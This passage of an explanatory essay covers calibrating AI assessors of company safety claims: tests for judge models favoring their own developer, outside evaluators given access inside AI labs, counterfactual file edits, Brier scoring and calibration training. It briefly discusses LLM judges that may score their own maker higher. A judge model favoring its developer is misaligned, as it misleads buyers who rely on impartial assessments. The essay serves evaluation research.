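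Company names could still matter through reputation. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and others in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, across judges from three developers. A test of favoritism therefore has to separate a model's loyalty from its general opinion of a company. Suppose a researcher puts developer A's name on one copy of a safety report and developer B's on another, and has both developers' models grade both copies:

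| | Copy naming A | Copy naming B | Advantage of A's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| B's model | 70 | 68 | 2 |

Both models rate A higher, possibly because of its reputation. The difference between 6 and 2 points depends on who made the judge. The researcher would also have to change product names and other clues, and use a report that wasn't in the models' training data.

Until someone runs such a test, a buyer could use judges from several developers and check whether any of them scores its own maker unusually high or a rival unusually low. Hiding names also helps when a judge only has to decide whether a document answers a question, but not when it has to decide whether the answer is true.

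### Letting outsiders in

Better assessors would still read mostly what developers wrote. But in late 2026, some developers began giving outside assessors access to their internal work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

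| | Who chooses the assessor | Who may redact or delay | What the developer no longer writes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by granting access | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | METR's account of what its staff saw |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays | The assessors' findings within the agreed scope |
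| Auditors under the White House deadline | The company that hires them | Not fixed by the deadline | The auditor's conclusions, if published |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their position inside the company, but a regulator, not the bank, chooses the examiners. In all three arrangements the developer has a say in who assesses it, as companies do with credit ratings and financial audits. None of the three announcements describes random assignment or repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

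Even so, the access could greatly improve the evidence. METR's staff can compare what Anthropic publishes with what they see inside, including material that employees wrote for each other rather than for assessors. The lack of a veto also matters because if Anthropic could block reports, it could let through only the favorable ones, much as issuers choose favorable ratings when they shop for them.

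Redactions and a narrow scope can bring back some of that problem. A developer could remove the paragraph that explains why a test failed, or agree to an assessment of one model and leave out a riskier one. Readers can allow for this if the report marks redactions and lists what the assessors asked to see but were not shown. Delays matter most around a release, because a warning is much less useful to customers after they have adopted the model.

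An AI assessor that reads one of these reports should record who wrote it, who could edit it and what it covered, as it would for a supplier's safety certificate. It shouldn't treat the report as support for everything else the developer publishes. If METR confirms that a developer ran a particular test, for example, that doesn't support the developer's claims about its training data. Having METR at both Anthropic and OpenAI could also help the assessor compare the two, provided METR gets similar access at each.

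The White House deadline is harder to judge because the value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks and is allowed to publish. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before those standards are set.

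## Training and testing calibrated skepticism

Better access gives an assessor better evidence, but a developer still has to check whether the assessor gives each piece the right weight. The developer can edit a file and see how the verdict changes, or compare the assessor's probabilities with what the suppliers turned out to have done. Editing takes little time or money, but an assessor could respond correctly to every edit and still be far too optimistic about suppliers in general, which only the comparison with outcomes would reveal.

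### Four edits to one file

The developer makes copies of the stamping plant's file that each differ from the original in one respect. Before running the test, the developer decides how each change should affect the verdict.

| Edit | How the verdict should move | Companion edit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the facts, polish the wording | Not at all | Make the wording clumsier |
| Change only the stated author | Up, if good news now comes from an independent inspector | Make the same swap on a page of bad news |
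| Remove one unfavorable fact | No higher than silence on that item deserves | Remove a favorable fact |
| Add one independent contrary record | Down, by the record's likelihood ratio | Add three copies of the record |

Testing an assessor only with edits that change the style isn't enough, because an assessor that gave every file a 70 would pass. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used edits that changed the correct verdict. It tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With cut-offs that kept verdicts stable under harmless edits, the judges left 94.5% of verdicts unchanged when only the style changed. But when an edit changed the correct verdict, they changed theirs only 31.9% of the time.

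All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been strengthened to make a firmer commitment. In a company report, broadening would be extending a claim from one plant to all of them, and strengthening would be changing "may reduce injuries" to "substantially reduces injuries". A company could easily strengthen claims while polishing its report, so the test should include many examples of strengthened claims.

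Wording edits need checking, since the rewriter in the climate experiment added made-up percentages. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used one copy of a model to rewrite transcripts of companies' calls with investors and a second copy to look for invented figures. The second copy may overlook the same errors as the first. Chen and colleagues used different model families to write, check and judge the edits, and relied on people to decide how each edit should affect the verdict.

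### How far the verdict should move

Suppose an assessor reads that the guards stayed on the presses all year. With the likelihood ratios from the first example, it should move from 50% to 60% if the plant wrote this, and to 90% if an inspector wrote it after unannounced visits. The companion edit changes the author of a page reporting four injuries. This should make little difference, because a plant that admits to four injuries is about as believable as an inspector who reports them. An assessor that discounts everything the plant writes would fail this part.

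The test should also include a source that deserves no weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompts for four-option questions included an answer predicted by a source described as right either 25% of the time or never. The first source's prediction contains no information, and the second's rules an option out. The two models tested this way still moved towards the predicted answer in both cases.

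If an assessor gets the author edit wrong, the developer needs to know why. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates poor estimates of a source's reliability from failure to use a good estimate. A developer could ask the assessor how often plants' safety claims are true, then check whether its verdict is consistent with its answer. The agents that Robinson and colleagues tested mostly failed to use good estimates. They could rate bad advice as bad but often followed it anyway.

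Removing an unfavorable fact can legitimately raise the verdict, because the assessor then knows less. In the earlier example, where quality was spread evenly from 0 to 1 and three-quarters of companies had evidence, the expected quality of a silent company was 0.33. If the plant's evidence showed quality of 0.1, deleting it should raise the assessment to 0.33, but not to the average of 0.5. The developer should delete items that the form asks for or that earlier reports contained, because the assessor can't react to the absence of an item it had no reason to expect.

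For the last edit, suppose the assessor is 60% confident that the plant is good after reading its policy claim, then sees a record of the plant failing an unannounced check. Since 10% of good plants and 90% of bad ones fail such checks, the assessor's confidence should drop to 14%. Three newspaper reports of the same failed check should leave it at 14%, but three independent failed checks should lower it to about 0.2%.

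Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that some models treat copies as new evidence. They gave four models false claims about invented people. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Telling these two models that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference.

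Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. It accepted 64% of the claims after seeing one report, but none after seeing three copies with a note that they shared a source. It should have given the three copies the same weight as one report. Without the note, it accepted every claim that came in three differently worded reports. A supplier could therefore gain more by rewording its press release for three websites than by posting the same text three times.

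A developer can also change the stated base rate but keep the evidence the same. If the prompt gives the share of good suppliers as 20% instead of 50%, the final odds should be a quarter as high, whatever the evidence. After the policy claim, for example, the assessor's belief that the supplier is good should be 27% instead of 60%. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied this standard to models judging whether texts were AI-written. Before post-training, the stage that teaches models to follow instructions, the models made only 6–51% of the right adjustment. After post-training, five of the six model families adjusted too much, and by different amounts for different texts.

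The developer should put all these edits into complete files. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found that models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. The developer should also check whether a crude rule, such as always preferring the shorter file, can pass the test. If it can, an assessor could do well without understanding the edits. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface features could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets when they saw the answers in pairs.

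### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

To check the assessor's probabilities, a developer needs to know what happened later, such as whether the organization had a safety violation or issued a restatement (a correction to its published accounts). The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If an assessor gives a plant a 70% chance of a violation, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if there is one and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if there isn't.

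The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and the assessor states q, its average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero only when q equals p, so the assessor can't gain by exaggerating or hedging. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The second part is uncertainty that only better evidence can reduce.

Half of the 100 suppliers in the earlier example are good. Of the 100, 45 good suppliers and 30 bad ones claim to have a safety policy. The last row uses the unannounced check instead of the claim.

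| Assessor | Chance of being good | Brier score | Approving above 50%: good rejected / bad approved | Approving above 80%: good rejected / bad approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% for all | 0.25 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Calibrated | 60% with claim, 20% without | 0.22 | 10% / 60% | 100% / 0% |
| Credulous | 90% with claim, 10% without | 0.29 | 10% / 60% | 10% / 60% |
| Distrustful | 10% for all | 0.41 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
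| Calibrated, using the check | 90% if passed, 10% if failed | 0.09 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

The calibrated assessor in the second row has a Brier score of (45 × 0.4² + 30 × 0.6² + 5 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.2²) ÷ 100 = 0.22. The credulous assessor makes the same errors at the 50% threshold because it ranks the suppliers in the same order. Its overconfidence affects its Brier score, and its approvals when the buyer wants to be 80% sure.

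The developer should also report errors on good and bad organizations separately, because the Brier score doesn't show whom the mistakes harm. The distrustful assessor never approves a bad supplier, so it would look perfect on a test that contained only bad ones.

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He et al., 2026) uses filings from 84 companies that had faced enforcement by the US securities regulator. In one task, eight models read 294 passages and judged whether each was misleading. Every passage was misleading, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The models flagged only 4% to 25% of them. That is a poor result, though some passages may have contained too little information to reveal the problem. Because the test included no honest passages, it can't show whether the model that flagged the most was more discerning or just more suspicious.

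False alarms matter even when an assessor catches every problem. In *AuditCopilot* (2025), GPT-5-mini found all 50 anomalies in a synthetic set of 5,000 ledger entries, but it also flagged 466 of the 4,950 normal ones. That was about half as many false alarms as a traditional test produced, and an auditor could reasonably check all 516 flagged entries. But if suppliers were flagged at the same rates, a buyer that dropped every flagged supplier would lose about nine honest ones for each dishonest one.

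Separate error rates also show whether a warning in the prompt has made the assessor more discerning or only more suspicious. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tried several ways of making models more resistant to misinformation. Three of them, including an unrelated message, made Llama 3.1 8B more skeptical but hardly changed how well it told true items from false ones. Some interventions did make other models better at telling them apart, so a developer has to test each prompt with the model that will use it.

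An assessor should be able to answer that it doesn't have enough evidence, but the test has to score that answer too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) considers training a forecasting model with a penalty of either 1 or 0.25 for each missing forecast. The smaller penalty equals the penalty for answering 50%. An honest probability never has a higher expected penalty than that, so with the smaller penalty an assessor couldn't improve its average by refusing the hard cases.

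Official records miss a lot of misconduct. If 100 of 1,000 companies falsify their accident figures and regulators catch 30, an assessor that puts the average risk at 3% will look calibrated, although the true rate is 10%. An assessor that correctly suspects one of the other 70 will appear to have raised a false alarm. Unannounced inspections at a random sample of companies, like the repeat visits in Gujarat, would give a much better estimate of the true rate.

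### Why famous cases make poor tests

Wirecard's old annual reports are an unreliable test for an assessor whose training data includes news from after June 2020, because that data probably includes reports that the money supposedly held in the company's trustee accounts didn't exist. The model could flag the accounts because of that coverage, then write a convincing explanation based on auditing rules. It might still miss an identical arrangement at an unknown company.

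Removing a company's name doesn't stop a model from recognizing it and recalling what happened, because details such as a German payments company's €1.9 billion in trustee accounts can still identify it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that masking leaves subtler traces for a model to recognize. Testing only on events after the model's training data ends removes this problem but leaves a short test period. If 2% of 500 companies restate their accounts in that period, the test has ten positive cases. An assessor that caught seven of them could have a true detection rate from about 40% to 90%.

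Memory can account for much of a model's apparent skill. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of the excess return from LLM trading strategies disappeared when researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and for the omission of failed companies.

Famous frauds were also unusually large and were eventually exposed, so they reveal little about small frauds that no journalist investigates. A buyer's own unpublished inspection results would make a better test, because they can't have been in the model's training data and they include ordinary suppliers. Invented files are useful for the edits, but they can't show how common misconduct is among real companies.

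### When companies respond to the weight

Companies put more effort into improving a report the more it counts, but the discussion so far has treated the file as fixed. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight a decision-maker should give data when the people supplying it respond to that weight.

In their model, each company has a true quality and a gaming ability, which reflects how cheaply or willingly it inflates its report. Suppose the two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A mean of 0 simply means that both are measured relative to the average company. If every company inflated its report by the same amount, the assessor could subtract it, so the harm comes from differences in gaming ability. Let w be the weight the assessor gives the report:

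report = quality + w × gaming ability

score = w × report = w × quality + w² × gaming ability

The score differs from true quality by (w − 1) × quality + w² × gaming ability. Since the two are independent with variance 1, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from giving real quality too little weight, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. The last two columns show the results if companies respond twice as strongly, which makes the second term 4w⁴.

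| How the assessor sets the weight | Weight | Error | Weight, stronger gaming | Error, stronger gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it fully | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Keeps refitting to new data | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

An assessor would be right to trust companies' reports fully if companies didn't adapt their reports to the assessor. Once they do, full trust is no better than ignoring the reports, and it is much worse when the gaming is stronger.

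A developer who sees scores going wrong will probably collect new reports and refit the model. When companies respond to a weight of w, the weight that best fits the new data is 1 ÷ (1 + w²). If the first weight is 1, refitting gives 0.50, then 0.80, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. At that point the best fit to the new data is the weight already in use, so no ordinary check would reveal a reason to change it.

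Frankel and Kartik show that the developer can do better by choosing a lower weight. Lowering it slightly from 0.68 makes very little difference to how well the assessor uses the reports it has, but it gives companies less reason to game them, so the reports become more informative. The best weight in this example is 0.59.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes discipline, because a weight of 0.74 would best fit the reports that companies write in response to it. If the developer switched to 0.74, the error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26 until companies noticed, then rise to 0.37.

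Refitting may never settle on a stable weight. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining overcomes this kind of feedback only under certain conditions. In the example, if companies responded three times as strongly as in the base case, the refitted weight would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, because companies would heavily inflate their reports each time the assessor trusted those reports again.

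AI writing tools could raise or lower the weight an assessor should give to companies' own reports. If the tools make it easier for companies to inflate reports, the weight should fall. But if they make all companies about equally good at inflating them, the reports become more informative again, because differences in that skill distort them less.

Lowering the weight also makes the assessor less calibrated. At a weight of 0.59, its scores underuse the data, and a calibration check would show this. A buyer could have the assessor state its best probability but base contracts on a separate score that responds less to the reports. Companies would then gain less from gaming their reports, provided the buyer didn't secretly use the probability as well. Competing vendors may find it hard to keep the lower weight, because any vendor that refits to today's reports will look more accurate for a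 while. Frankel and Kartik similarly predict that a competitive market would use the refitted weight. A large buyer or a standard-setter could more easily commit to the lower one.

The model assumes that gaming has no other value to the buyer. If the effort to score well also makes presses safer, or if the buyer wants the skill that produces a good report, more weight could be right. The figures 0.59 and 0.68 are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real assessor.

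### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

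reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the average reward is p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability accurately.

Rewarding calibration alone can go wrong on open questions. A model asked how many injuries a plant had could answer "a million" with zero confidence and get a perfect Brier score. The combined formula gives that answer 0, less than an honest attempt with some chance of being right would earn on average. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, removes that guarantee because logarithmic penalties have no limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then average about −0.31, less than the absurd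 answer's 0. The problem doesn't arise when the assessor only has to give the probability of a violation.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to learn how missing evidence affected its chances of being right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63% and 62%).

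On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. That is a large improvement, but the remaining error is still large, so an assessor trained on general questions could be badly calibrated on supplier files. Paragraphs in the experiment were also missing at random, so the training would not teach a model what it implies when a company chooses to leave something out.

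### Learning when to change an answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to reject bad arguments and to accept good ones. They had two models debate trivia questions and branched each conversation into several possible replies. The replies that led to more correct answers later in the debate became the preferred training examples. One version used only examples of resisting, another only examples of accepting, and a third a balanced mix. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

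| Training | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accept only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resist only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

The model trained only to resist is the clearest evidence here of blanket distrust. It almost stopped accepting corrections, and it wasn't better at keeping right answers, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. However, on a separate test that contained only misinformation, it adopted 15% of the false claims, compared with 23% for the balanced model and 61% for the untrained one, so a developer who used only that test would have chosen the wrong model.

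Balanced training may transfer less well to company claims. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether a smaller model with balanced training changed its answer depended on how plausible it considered the two answers. That works for trivia, where the model often has relevant knowledge. It would help much less with the stamping plant, because four injuries and no injuries are both plausible. To learn to discount interested sources, the model would need training examples in which the speaker's motive or record matters and general knowledge isn't enough to determine the answer.

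The edited files could also serve as training examples. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains small judges on pairs in which only the response changes and the correct label flips. A developer could do the same with two copies of a safety report that differ only in the named author. The final test would then need edits made by other people or another model, because the assessor might have learned only to recognize how the training edits were written.

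### Learning from what happened next

Fine-tuning on outcomes is the most direct method. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tried it on US companies' filings. They generated 6,109 questions from the filings' risk sections, such as whether a betting company would have to leave a state by a certain date. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the earlier filings, using the Brier score as the penalty, and tested it on 500 questions from later ones.

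| Forecaster | Brier score | Average gap between stated and observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.198 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.199 | 0.08 |
| Always the base rate | 0.224 | Not reported |
| Same model before training | 0.238 | 0.14 |

Training took the model from worse than the base rate to somewhat better than it, and greatly improved its calibration. The difference between its Brier score and GPT-5's is too small to matter in a test of this size.

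The experiment doesn't show that the model can detect dishonesty. Another model produced the labels from the same companies' later filings. If a company kept a problem out of both filings, the label would be "didn't happen", and training would reward the model for believing the company. Some questions also weren't about misconduct, such as whether a company would announce a share buyback. An assessor of suppliers would need outcomes recorded by inspectors, courts or customers.

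Such outcomes are scarce. Turtel and colleagues had 5,609 training questions because a model could write and label them automatically, while *AuditFraudBench* found only 84 usable enforcement cases. Outcomes also arrive slowly. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains forecasting agents on real-world outcomes day by day, but a false injury table might go undetected for years.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training too long on a small set of outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that rewarding a single realized outcome can teach a model to rationalize it. For example, a model trained on a freak accident at a careful plant might learn to treat the plant's good safety records as a warning sign.

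The survey also describes correcting a model's probabilities afterwards without changing the model, which takes less work. One such method did better than fine-tuning a model for forecasting. Suppose a buyer inspects 60 suppliers to which the assessor gave an 80% chance of passing, and 36 pass. The buyer should then read "80%" as roughly 60%, give or take 12 points. This correction can be useful with only a few dozen inspections, but it can't improve the assessor's ranking of suppliers.

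### What researchers have tried on companies

| Part of the design | Tried on company documents | Still a proposal for AI assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the wording | Climate answers and earnings calls | Having people confirm that the facts stayed the same |
| Changing only the stated author | Not in these experiments, which used other texts | Swapping a supplier's name for an inspector's |
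| Removing an unfavorable fact | 20 company filings | Comparing the change with what silence is worth |
| Adding a contrary record | Not in this form | Adding inspection results and copies of them |
| Rewards based on the Brier score | Risk questions from US filings | Using violations that outsiders found |
| Balanced persuasion training | No, trivia and commonsense questions | Using arguments from interested companies |
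| Committing to a lower weight | No, a theoretical result | Measuring how suppliers respond to different weights |

A buyer could do most of the testing without training a model. It could inspect 200 suppliers at random without warning, use half the results to correct the assessor's probabilities, and keep the other half for the test. Meanwhile, it could run the edits on the same suppliers' files. To learn how companies respond, it could tell randomly chosen groups of suppliers that their written reports will count for more or less of the score, then compare the next year's reports with inspections.
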